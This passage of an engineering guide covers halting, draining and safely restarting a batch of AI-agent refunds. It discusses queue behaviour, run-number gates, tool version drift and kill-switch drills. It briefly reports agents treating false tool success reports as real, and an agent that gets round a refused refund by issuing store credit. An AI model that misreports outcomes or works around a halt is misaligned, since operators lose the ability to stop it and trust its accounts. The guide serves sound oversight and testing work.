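Once the period has passed, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The shop should look up the refund, inspect the original request in Stripe's dashboard and check Stripe's event notifications. If it still can't tell whether the refund went through, it should contact support before trying again.

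Liu and colleagues note that a new attempt is still permitted if the first is proven to have failed. Refund 689 could therefore go out on Tuesday, because the shop has established that the first attempt never took effect and no longer can. Expiry does not affect the 310 queued refunds, because no worker has sent them and the company has never received their keys.

The gate can enforce the limit. Let *s* be the time of the first attempt, *L* the lifetime of the key, and *m* a margin for delays on the way. The gate should allow a repeat that relies on the key only at a time *t* when

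*t* + *m* < *s* + *L*

Later attempts don't extend the period. With a one-hour margin, the last safe time to retry refund 684 is just before 9:00 on Tuesday. Whoever is responsible for a refund whose outcome is unknown should have an earlier deadline, so they can still retry it under the original key.

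## Handling queued work during the halt and on restart

The shop knows what happened to all 690 refunds its workers sent, but another 310, worth 24,800 euros, have not gone out. Suppose the operator halted the batch because the amounts looked too high, and the halt lasts four hours while somebody checks them. The amounts turn out to be right, so every customer should get the money exactly once. Developers design most queue software to finish every job whatever happens, so it can interfere with a halt.

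### Where the unfinished jobs are

A job is one entry in the queue, here one refund. At the moment of a halt, it can be in one of four states:

- *Waiting*: it is in the queue and no worker has fetched it.
- *Taken*: a worker has fetched it but has not started it.
- *Scheduled*: it is due later, such as a reminder email for nine o'clock tomorrow.
- *Running*: a worker is carrying it out. These are the ten refunds in flight.

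Workers often fetch jobs in advance to save time. A setting called *prefetch* limits how many unfinished jobs a worker may hold. RabbitMQ's *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms*, part of the manual for a widely used message queue, recommends values between 100 and 300 for most uses because they give good throughput. The table shows how prefetch affects the refund batch if the shop has ten workers.

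| Prefetch per worker | Running | Taken | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 310 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 280 |
| 100 | 10 | 310 | 0 |

With a prefetch of 100, the ten workers fetch all 1,000 refunds at the start. At 138 seconds, an operator who looks only at waiting jobs sees an empty queue and may think the batch has finished. Pausing the queue then would not stop any of the remaining refunds. According to RabbitMQ's *Consumers*, cancelling a worker's subscription stops new deliveries but neither discards nor requeues the jobs the worker already has.

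An agent that pays money should therefore use a prefetch of 1. This lowers throughput, according to RabbitMQ, but the few milliseconds it takes to fetch a job hardly matter when each refund takes 2 seconds. The examples below use a prefetch of 4, so 30 refunds are in the workers' memory and 280 are in the queue.

Scheduled jobs can be just as hard to see. In Celery, a task queue for Python programs, workers fetch a scheduled job immediately and keep it in memory until it is due, according to Celery's *Calling Tasks*. A reminder email scheduled for tomorrow may therefore have already left the queue.

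### What Python and Java do on shutdown

Small agents often keep their queue inside the program, in a worker pool from the language's standard library. In Python's *concurrent.futures*, the default shutdown call refuses new jobs but runs every job already in the pool, so the shop would pay all 310 waiting refunds. If the call is told not to wait, it returns immediately, but the pool still finishes the backlog before the program exits.

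Python programmers usually put a pool in a "with" block, which makes the same default shutdown call when the program leaves the block. If a stop order raises an error inside the block, the program still pays the queued refunds before it leaves.

The cancel_futures option fixes this by cancelling the jobs that have not started and letting the running ones finish, as a drain requires. However, the pool doesn't return a list of the cancelled jobs, so the shop needs to keep its own. Python also counts a cancelled job as "done", so a progress display based on that count would show 1,000 refunds done when the workers had sent only 690.

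According to Java's *Interface ExecutorService*, the shutdown command runs every job already submitted, while shutdownNow returns the waiting jobs as a list without starting them. The list is useful because it identifies the 310 refunds that never started. But shutdownNow makes only a best effort to stop jobs that are already running, usually by sending an interrupt that their code may ignore.

The same page gives an example that combines the two by calling shutdown, waiting up to 60 seconds, and calling shutdownNow if jobs remain. This is sensible for a web server but very expensive for the refund batch. At 5 refunds a second, the workers would send another 300 refunds, worth 24,000 euros, during the wait, and shutdownNow would prevent only the remaining 10.

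A thread pool can finish closing while a job is still running, so a closed pool does not prove that the run has drained. Meumertzheim (2025), in *Docs for ExecutorService#close and canceled tasks*, traced a fault in the build tool Bazel to a Java pool whose close command did not wait for a job that was cancelled while running. Bateman (2025) replied in the same discussion that this type of pool treated cancelled jobs as completed.

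### What Celery does

Celery keeps jobs in a separate program, such as RabbitMQ or the in-memory database Redis, and its workers can run on many machines. Its *Workers Guide* describes several ways to stop jobs, with quite different effects.

| Command | Waiting jobs | Taken jobs | Running jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke | Workers skip them | Workers skip them | Finish |
| Revoke with the terminate option | Workers skip them | Workers skip them | Celery kills the process |
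| Cancel consumer | Stay in the queue | May still run | Finish |
| Warm shutdown | Stay in the queue | Go back to the queue if unacknowledged | Finish |

Revoking a job broadcasts its identifier to all workers, which keep a list of revoked jobs in memory. If every worker restarts, the list is lost unless the operator has configured a file to store it. Operators often restart all the workers during an incident, and the workers can then run every revoked refund still in the queue. With Redis, the broadcast reaches only the workers connected at that moment, according to Celery's *Using Redis*.

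Since version 5.6, Celery has marked a job as revoked as soon as the operator revokes it, so a job with that status may still be in the queue.

An operator can also revoke jobs by a label, such as the run's name, instead of listing 310 identifiers. However, Celery does not keep the revoked labels across restarts.

Celery's terminate option kills the process running a job. By the time the signal arrives, that process may have started another job, so the operator could interrupt the wrong one. Celery's documentation describes the option as a last resort for stuck jobs and warns developers never to call it from a program.

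Cancelling the consumer is the better command for holding a batch because it stops workers from fetching from a particular queue. However, a restarted worker normally resumes fetching from its configured queues, so the operator must also change the worker's queue configuration.

Celery can list the running, reserved and scheduled jobs that workers hold. By default, it waits only one second for their replies. A worker that doesn't reply in time may be slow rather than down, and its jobs belong in the count of unfinished work.

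An upgrade can also change what a command does. Before version 5.7, a warm shutdown of Celery's thread pool waited for jobs that had not yet started. It now cancels them.

### Why a job reappears when its worker stops

If a worker never acknowledges a job, the queue gives it to another worker. Many queues time this with a *lease*, a period during which only one worker is assigned the job.

| Queue | When an unacknowledged job comes back |
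|---|---|
| Amazon SQS | After 30 seconds by default, up to a maximum of 12 hours |
| Celery with Redis | After 1 hour by default |
| RabbitMQ | When it detects that the worker's connection has closed, or after 30 minutes by default |

A four-hour halt outlasts all of these defaults. The lease can also be too short for normal work. In an example from AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS*, a 10-second job has a 2-second lease, so another worker receives it while the first is still working on it. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* warns that even when the lease is long enough, a standard queue may deliver a job twice within it.

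Suppose that the shop uses RabbitMQ and the operator stops the batch only by killing the workers:

1. At 138 seconds, the operator kills ten workers. They hold ten refunds they have sent and thirty they have taken.
2. RabbitMQ detects the closed connections and puts all forty refunds back in the queue.
3. The software that supervises the workers starts ten new ones.
4. The new workers fetch the forty refunds and send them, then continue with the other 280.

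The payment company had already paid eight of the ten refunds in flight. If nothing detects the repeats, those customers will receive another 640 euros in total. RabbitMQ marks redelivered jobs, but it would mark all forty refunds, and only the ledger shows which ten the workers had sent.

Workers can avoid such repeats by acknowledging each job just before they start it. This is Celery's default, which its *Glossary* calls early acknowledgement. If a worker dies while running a refund, the refund stays out of the queue and its ledger entry becomes "unknown". For payments, that is usually better than requeuing it automatically.

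Developers who worry about losing jobs often choose late acknowledgement, where the worker acknowledges a job only after finishing it. But by default, Celery still doesn't redeliver a job if only the process running it is killed, because it assumes that an administrator who kills a job doesn't want it to restart. Another setting makes Celery redeliver these jobs, which recovers jobs interrupted by crashes but also restarts jobs that an operator deliberately killed. *5 tips for writing production ready celery tasks*, a post on the delivery company Wolt's engineering blog, recommends this setting for most developers who use late acknowledgement.

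With Redis, a scheduled Celery job can outlast its lease because workers don't acknowledge the job until it starts. For example, a job due in six hours outlasts a one-hour lease. Celery's documentation warns that such a job can run repeatedly.

### Checking the halt twice

A worker should check for a halt before it takes a job and again immediately before it sends the action, because the two checks prevent different problems.

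If workers checked for a halt only when taking a job, the 30 refunds they had already taken would still go out after the halt. Sending them would take 6 seconds and cost 2,400 euros. A scheduled job could be sent much later, because its worker may have taken it a day before the halt. Preventing this requires a check at sending, which belongs at the gate.

If workers checked only when sending, no money would move, but they would keep fetching jobs that the gate then refused. With a 30-second lease, each of the 310 refunds could come back 480 times in four hours, causing almost 149,000 refusals. Many queues also move a job to a separate *dead-letter queue* after a set number of failed attempts. If the limit is five, all 310 refunds could be there within about two and a half minutes, mixed with jobs that are actually faulty.

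### Refusing a worker that wakes up late

A stop flag works only while the halt lasts. Suppose a worker freezes with an unsent refund in its memory:

1. Just before the halt, worker 6 takes the refund for order 4820, and its machine freezes.
2. The operator halts the batch.
3. The customer calls, and an employee pays the 80 euros by bank transfer.
4. Four hours later, the operator lifts the halt.
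5. Worker 6 wakes up, finds no halt, and sends the refund.

The customer now has 160 euros. An idempotency key would not help, because the payment company has never seen this refund.

A *run number* prevents this. The shop writes a number, say 7, into every job of the batch, and the gate stores the lowest number it accepts. To halt the batch, the operator raises the gate's minimum to 8, so the gate refuses every job. At the restart, the shop writes 8 into the jobs a person has cleared. The copy in worker 6's memory still has a 7, so the gate refuses it however late it arrives.

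The number has to stay with the job. If workers looked up the current number just before sending, worker 6 would read 8 when it resumed, and the old refund would go through. Sub-agents must also inherit the job's number.

The minimum must also never go down. If the shop restored the gate's database from a backup made before the halt, the minimum would return to 7 and the halt would no longer be in effect. After any such restore, the operator should raise the minimum above every number ever issued.

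An obsolete number should stop only actions, not late replies to refunds already sent.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) puts a similar check at the last step before an action takes effect. Each admitted call gets a signed token with a generation number, and a final guard rejects any token that is out of date or already used.

In a test that redirected admitted calls to a different version of the tool, the guard refused the call in all 20 trials, while a simpler design without the guard ran the call on the wrong version every time. The same approach would stop worker 6 if the worker had passed the gate before freezing, provided the guard was part of the sender.

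### Discarding, holding or setting aside

During the halt, the operator has to decide what to do with the jobs that have not run.

| | What the operator does | Main risk | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | Deletes the job | Nobody does work that is still needed | Jobs that lose their purpose during the halt |
| Hold | Leaves it in the queue and stops workers fetching it | A restarted worker fetches it | A halt of a few minutes |
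| Set aside | Moves it to a store that no worker reads | Somebody forgets it | A long halt, or doubts about the jobs |

Discarding works for queued jobs that the agent can easily create again, such as a request for an item's current price. It is wrong for the refunds because the shop still owes the customers their money.

Holding the jobs in the queue takes the least effort and keeps them in order, but one worker with the wrong settings can start fetching them again. With Redis's default settings, a crash can also lose jobs added since its last snapshot, according to Celery. The shop should therefore keep the original list of 1,000 refunds somewhere else.

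For a four-hour halt, the shop should set the refunds aside. An employee copies all 310 into a table, checks the count, and only then deletes them from the queue. If the employee deleted them first, a fault before the copy was complete could lose them.

The shop should try this procedure before an incident, because a queue may not do what its operator expects. For example, when a worker rejects a job without putting it back in the queue, RabbitMQ moves the job to a dead-letter queue if one is configured, and otherwise deletes it.

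A table also makes urgent cases easier to handle. During the halt, twelve customers tell the shop they can't wait, and an employee pays them by bank transfer. The employee marks each refund as "paid by hand" before making the transfer, for the same reason that a worker writes "sent" in the ledger before sending.

### When the tool changes during the halt

A halt gives developers time to repair or replace a tool, so a job that waited through the halt may run on different software than it was written for. Kim and Kang show that this can change what the job does, even if the job itself stays the same.

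They used the GitHub MCP Server, which lets agents work with the code-hosting service GitHub. An agent can create a *repository*, a store for a project's files, by giving only a name for it. The new repository is private by default in version 1.4.0 and public by default in version 1.3.0.

1. An agent using version 1.4.0 asked for a new repository and gave only a name, which meant a private one.
2. The call was held before it ran.
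3. The server went back to version 1.3.0.
4. The held call ran unchanged and requested a public repository.

The experiment sent the requests to a local recorder, so it created no repository on GitHub. But both versions were official releases, and the call was valid under both. A person who had approved the call would have approved a private repository.

In another test, a model wrote a tool call while the tool's default was safe, and the default changed while the call awaited permission. The tool server announced that its tools had changed, but the software running the agent kept the old arguments, and all 12 held calls produced the new effect.

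A tool's behavior can change during the halt even if its description doesn't, so comparing descriptions before and after is not enough. DBHub, a server that gives agents access to databases, had the same relevant description in versions 0.22.2 and 0.22.6. But in read-only mode, 0.22.2 let a certain command change the database, while 0.22.6 blocked the command.

Kim and Kang's remedy is *formation-consistent dispatch*. When a model writes a call, the system records the exact version of the tool the model was using. It may also record one replacement version, but only if source code analysis or human review shows that this call would stay within what was approved. The replacement can run the call only after the old version has finished all its admitted work, including calls with unknown outcomes. To run on a version approved later, the call must be written and approved again.

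They compared this with simpler rules for six calls written under version 1.4.0, which had since been retired and replaced by 1.3.0. Three calls explicitly set the repository to private, and three omitted the setting.

| Rule | Explicit calls completed | Calls with the setting left out | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse every call on the new version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
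| Allow every call on the new version | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The analysis needs a hand-written profile for each tool operation. Kim and Kang wrote four, which handled 29 of 32 official releases without changes and passed the other three to a person. The guarantee depends on the profile's accuracy, and an organization with dozens of tools may not want to write them all.

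A team can get much of the benefit by recording the tool's version in each job and comparing it with the current version on restart. If the version has changed, the job needs a new proposal and a new approval. Keeping the old version for the waiting jobs would avoid that work, but it doesn't help if the old version caused the halt.

Stating every important argument explicitly also helps. The calls that specified a private repository created one under both versions. Explicit arguments protect against a changed default, but not against a change in how the tool interprets a value. If a new version of the refund tool counted in cents, a refund of "80" would pay 80 cents.

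### Restarting the batch

1. Resolve the unknown outcomes.
2. Recheck every job's approval, purpose and deadline, and the version of its tool.
3. Issue a new run number and write it into the jobs that pass.
4. Release a few jobs slowly.
5. Compare the results with the payment company's records.
6. Raise the rate in steps.

The shop settles the unknown outcomes first because until then it can't tell how much of its budget is left or which customers it still owes. Both were resolved about 16 minutes after the halt. If one had stayed open, the shop could still have released the other refunds, since they don't depend on each other. It would have left out the unresolved refund and counted its 80 euros as spent.

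Rechecking the approval means asking whether the person who approved the refunds would still do so given what the shop now knows. One approval can cover the whole batch if it refers to a fixed list of orders and amounts. Rechecking the purpose means asking whether each customer is still owed the money. This check removes the twelve refunds already paid by hand and leaves 298. Without it, the shop would pay those twelve customers a total of 960 euros a second time.

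Deadlines matter more for some queued jobs than for others. An email about an offer that ended at noon should not go out at two o'clock. Celery lets a developer give a job an expiry time, after which workers mark it as revoked instead of running it. A refund job should not have an expiry time, because the customer is still owed the money.

The starting rate depends on how much the shop can afford to lose before somebody notices a fault. If it accepts a loss of 800 euros, or 10 refunds, and needs 2 minutes to notice a fault and stop, it can start at 5 refunds a minute. At that rate, all 298 refunds would take about an hour, so the shop speeds up as the results come in.

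| Stage | Rate | Refunds | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 5 a minute | 25 | 5 minutes |
| Middle | 30 a minute | 90 | 3 minutes |
| Full | 5 a second | 183 | 37 seconds |

Before each increase, an employee checks that the payment company's records match the ledger in number, amount and recipient. If a fault affects 10% of refunds at random, 25 refunds have a 93% chance of including at least one wrong one. If it affects only 2%, the chance is 90% after 115 refunds. A rarer fault could still go unnoticed, and at full speed the remaining refunds would be sent before anybody could react. If that risk is too high, the shop can stay at the middle rate and finish about six minutes later.

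The gate's refusals are also worth monitoring. A refusal for an old run number means a worker from before the halt is still active, and somebody should find it.

Celery can change the rate limit for a type of job while its workers are running, but this has no effect on workers whose settings disable rate limits. The limit applies to each worker instance separately, so ten instances with a limit of 5 jobs a minute can start 50 a minute in total. It is therefore simplest to restart with one instance.

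### The final accounts

Two refunds remain, both of which the ledger lists as failed. Each needs a new ledger entry, because a failed entry is final.

Refund 689 never reached the payment company, so the shop sends it again under the new run number. It keeps the original idempotency key, which is less than 24 hours old, in case the evidence of failure is wrong.

The other customer had closed the card account, so repeating the request would only produce another refusal. The shop instead asks for new bank details and pays by transfer. The transfer is a different payment to a different account, so it gets its own reference.

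| How the customer got the money | Refunds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the agent before the restart | 688 | €55,040 |
| Paid by hand during the halt | 12 | €960 |
| Released from the queue | 298 | €23,840 |
| Reissued after failing | 2 | €160 |
| Total | 1,000 | €80,000 |

The shop should check these figures against outside records. The payment company's statement should show 987 refunds, worth 78,960 euros, and the bank's should show 13 transfers, worth 1,040 euros. The totals could match even if one customer was paid twice and another not at all, so an employee should also check that each of the 1,000 order numbers appears exactly once across the two statements.

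## Testing the stop before it is needed

The shop's accounts balanced because the gate, the ledger and the queue all worked during the halt. An operator can't count on that if nobody has tried them together, or if people have only used the switch in one way. Cloudflare (2025), which relays and protects web traffic, reported an outage that began when staff used a kill switch that turns off misbehaving filter rules. They had used it several times before, but on 5 December 2025, following their procedure, they applied it for the first time to a rule that runs another set of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly, but a years-old bug made it fail when it looked for the skipped rule's results. The outage affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves and lasted some 25 minutes.

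A kill switch has to take effect everywhere within seconds, so operators cannot roll out a halt gradually and watch for errors. They have to test each kind of stop on each kind of action beforehand.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it | Refund batch with a working gate |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the order to the last committed action | Compare the order with the last commit | About 2 seconds |
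| Actions committed after the order | Count them, split by whether the gate released them before or after the order | Up to 10 released before, 0 after |
| Unknown outcomes left, and the age of the oldest | Count "unknown" entries at the drain deadline and follow each to its end | 2, both resolved within about 16 minutes |
| Queued jobs that ran anyway | Compare the jobs waiting at the halt with the actions that took effect | 0 of 310 |

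The second measure needs the split because a gate can't recall what it has released.

A switch that stops everything does well on all four measures, so the shop should also count how much healthy work it stops. *Airlock* tested this in a smart home where a faulty schedule made an assistant send wrong commands to a lamp while a separate agent controlled two other devices correctly. Blocking every device command after a late alert stopped the wrong lamp commands, but it also stopped all ten commands from the healthy agent. A selective stop blocked the same lamp commands and let all ten healthy ones through.

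Stops can also be slower under load. In *Airlock*'s pilot runs, 99% of stop commands took effect within 187 to 329 milliseconds, depending on the site. In the main runs, that limit reached 2.3 seconds at the busiest site. At 5 refunds a second, the slower stop would let through 12 extra refunds instead of 2. The shop should run its drill at full load and record the slowest stop as well as the average.

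The drill also needs a control run without a halt, because stopping a batch that was about to end anyway doesn't test the switch. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) counts the commands an agent runs after a halt, and runs the same task without a halt to confirm that the task would otherwise finish.

### Why the counts must come from the receiving system

For a drill, the receiving system can be a test payment service that keeps a numbered record of every request and every refund. The agent's log is a poor substitute for that record because it contains only what the tools returned.

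*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with an airline booking tool that reported success but left the reservation unchanged. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those runs, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation, and in 27 it saw the reservation only after relying on the report. In the other 17, the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation but still treated the change as made. A count of changes based on these agents' logs would include some that never happened. Stops often produce the opposite error. In Khan's framework tests, for example, a log could show a call as cancelled even though its action took effect.

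Checking the final state of the receiving system isn't enough either. Zhu and colleagues point out that it can be correct even after an extra irreversible action. If the shop pays a customer twice and then charges one payment back, the balance is right, but the customer has seen three transactions instead of one.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected ten kinds of fault into a program for running agents and counted effects in a record separate from the program's own ledger. One version of the program had a ledger and idempotency keys but could not check the target after a crash to see what had happened. In 100 crashes that came just after an action took effect, this version never repeated an action but left all 100 outcomes unknown, a failure that a test counting only duplicates would have missed.

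Two practical details affect the counts:

- The operator's clock and the payment service's clock may differ by seconds. If the test sends the service a harmless marker request at the moment of the order, the order and the refunds appear in one numbered record.
- The test has to outlast the queue's longest lease. With Celery's one-hour default on Redis, a ten-minute drill can't show whether halted jobs come back. A test system can use one-minute leases instead.

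### A drill for each point of an action's path

The tester adds a pause to the worker, holds a refund at a chosen point, orders the halt, and then lets the worker continue.

| Point of the halt | How to create it | Expected at the payment service | Expected in the shop's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Pause the worker before it calls the gate | No request | The gate refuses, and the job stays in the queue or a holding table |
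| Between release and sending | Pause the worker after the gate's answer | One refund if the release is still valid, otherwise none | "Committed" or "failed", to match |
| After commit, before the reply | Let the service pay, then drop its reply | One refund and no repeat | "Unknown" after the timeout, "committed" after a query |
| During a retry wait | Have the first attempt fail, then halt before the second | Only the first attempt | "Failed" or "unknown", depending on the first reply, and no retry timer left |
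| During approval | Halt while the question is open, then click "approve" | No request | The click has no effect |
| Switch's store unreachable | Cut the gate off from its store | No newly released refunds after the cut | The gate refuses everything, and the halt holds when the store returns |

The test still passes if a refund arrives after the stop order, provided the gate released it before the order and the release has not expired. The tester should run this case twice with the two-second expiry suggested earlier, letting the worker continue after one second in the first run and after five in the second. Only the first refund should arrive.

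The tester should add a lost-reply case in which the service pays the refund a minute after the worker times out. The ledger must keep the refund marked "unknown" until both the commit bound and the query's lag have passed.

The last case is the easiest to misread because the gate refuses every refund when the store fails, so the batch looks halted before anybody orders a stop. If the operator orders a stop during the failure and the gate never saves the order, the workers will carry on when the store returns. The screen should show the order as "not saved", and the gate should stay closed until it has saved the order or a person opens it.

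The choice of test action matters too. When Xu dropped replies, the action took effect twice in 33 of 50 trials for each of the simpler systems. In the other 17, the change was valid only once, so the target rejected the repeat. A drill that used only changes like these would pass a system that repeats everything. A partial refund is a better test because the payment service may accept it twice.

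The test should also record that each fault occurred. Xu's first set of trials with lost and delayed replies lacked this record, so Xu could not interpret 500 trials on each of two platforms and had to run a new set.

### What a series of clean trials proves

If a stop fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the stop works in all *n* trials, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is the rate that would give it a 5% chance of passing them all. For large *n*, this limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the stop could still fail about 1% of the time, because a stop with that failure rate would have a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300.

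| Clean independent trials | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

If the shop divides 300 trials evenly among the six points of the drill, each point gets only 50, and a fault at one point could still occur in about 6% of halts there. Lowering that figure to 1% at every point takes 1,800 trials, or five hours at 10 seconds each.

Repeated trials of the same case add less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Xu recorded 7,513 trials per platform, all from 24 constructed cases. One comparison was between the full system and the simplest one after lost or delayed replies. If every trial is treated as independent, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is about 10⁻¹⁹. When the trials are grouped by case, the full system did better in 8 of 12 cases and equally well in the other 4, which gives a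 probability of about 0.8%. Xu offers the second figure only as an illustration, but it shows how much the first depends on assuming independence.

If the shop halts the same refund at the same millisecond 300 times, the result is closer to one trial than to 300. The test should vary the moment of the halt, the tool, the load and the number of workers. If a trial fails and a developer fixes the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested different code.

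Passing the main test also doesn't show that the rest works. Joshi's tests for the core of 22 design rules passed, but when Joshi checked the rules in full, 8 failed, including the one about stopping.

### How Khan checked SoundGate

The gate's decisions follow a few simple rules, so Khan could go beyond trials. Khan wrote a model, a precise mathematical description of SoundGate's rules, and checked it with three tools:

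- Verus proved that the model, handling one request at a time, never releases a rejected action, a repeat or an action from a halted run. It also proved that an action that needs approval waits for it.
- TLC, a model checker, tried every order in which requests, decisions and halts can arrive in small systems. The largest search covered about 75 million states in 29 minutes and found no violation.
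- TLAPS, a proof system, extended the result to any number of runs and actions.

These results apply to the model, but the running program could differ from it. Khan therefore ran the same 12 million random operations on both, and they always matched. By the rule of three, they should differ less than once in 4 million operations of that kind. For a system with two runs and two keys, Khan also compared every possible operation from each of the 729 possible states. A fourth tool, Loom, ran small tests of the real code with every possible interleaving of two threads.

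The work exposed faults that ordinary tests had missed. Randomised testing revealed the double release of a waiting refund, described earlier. Model checking showed that if a person rejected an action after its release, the gate listed it as both released and rejected. An operator who looked only at the rejections could conclude that a payment had not gone out when it had. Elsewhere in the paper, Khan names two other defects, one in keys shared by several runs and one in clearing old records, so the total may be higher than two.

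Khan also planted five faults in the gate to see whether the checks would catch them. Comparing the gate with the model caught four. The fifth mattered only when an approval and a halt arrived together, and only Loom caught it. The shop can test its own drill the same way, by removing the halt check from one worker and confirming that the drill fails.

Khan also tested crashes and lost connections. After Khan killed the gate during a run and restarted it, the gate still refused repeated actions and actions from halted runs. When the gate was not running, the wrapper refused to act. None of 180,000 malformed messages caused a release. In the version with three copies, Khan killed the leading copy, and another took over within 1.9 seconds and refused a repeated action. Khan ran this last test once and calls it a demonstration.

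A team using a verified gate such as SoundGate still needs the drill, because the proof does not cover everything that could fail. The team still has to trust the compiler, the standard library, the operating system and the disk. The proof also excludes the software that keeps the three copies in agreement, the wrappers, the choice of keys and the people who approve actions. It does not guarantee that a waiting action ever gets a decision.

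### What fault injection tools leave out

Several tools inject faults into agents, but they mainly test how an agent handles a broken tool or a bad reply. For example, the "timeout" and "network error" faults in the Strands Agents toolkit cancel the tool call before it runs, so the refund never happens and a retry is always safe. The toolkit doesn't simulate the dangerous timeout, in which the company pays the refund but the reply is lost. Its other faults let the tool run and then damage the reply, which is closer to that case, but the agent still receives something.

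The toolkit's scoring doesn't suit a halt either. It rates how clearly the agent reports a failure, how much of the task it completes, and how well it recovers, which includes trying varied approaches. An agent that issued store credit after the gate refused a refund could score better than one that correctly stopped at once.

Other tools work at different points:

- *AgentCheck* (2026) changes the reply that a tool call returns.
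- MCP-Injector, from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), adds wrong content, timing failures and badly formed data to tool calls.
- AgentChaos alters the model's replies, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026).
- The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay tool calls, model calls and messages between agents.

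In a drill, a delay holds a call open while the tester orders the halt. To simulate a lost reply, the shop can put a small relay in front of the test payment service. The relay forwards the refund, waits for the service to pay, and drops the reply. Li's LIMBO simulates lost replies and late effects, but it was built to grade agents. Xu's test program comes closest to the drill because it includes hard stops and crashes before or after an effect, but Xu has not published the code.

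### How often to rehearse, and who may give the orders

A reasonable schedule is to run the automated drill every night and before any change to a worker, queue, tool or framework goes live. Every three months, the people who would handle a real incident should halt and restart a small real batch. This catches problems that a test system can hide, such as an expired password or a missing permission.

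Cloudflare found such a problem in its own emergency procedures. It protects its internal tools with its own products, so a network-wide outage could lock staff out of the tools they needed to fix it. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare built backup ways to log in to 18 key services and practised with small teams. On 7 April 2026, it held a drill with more than 200 staff. The shop's switch should likewise work when the agent's own servers and the usual login system are down.

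Anyone on duty should be able to order a halt without asking a manager, and an automatic monitor may trigger one too. A restart should need both someone who can explain what went wrong and someone else who is responsible for the money. Halting should be easier than restarting because a late refund does less harm than a wrong one.

The rehearsal should also measure how long people take to order the stop after the first visible sign of trouble, because that delay usually matters more than the delay in the switch itself.
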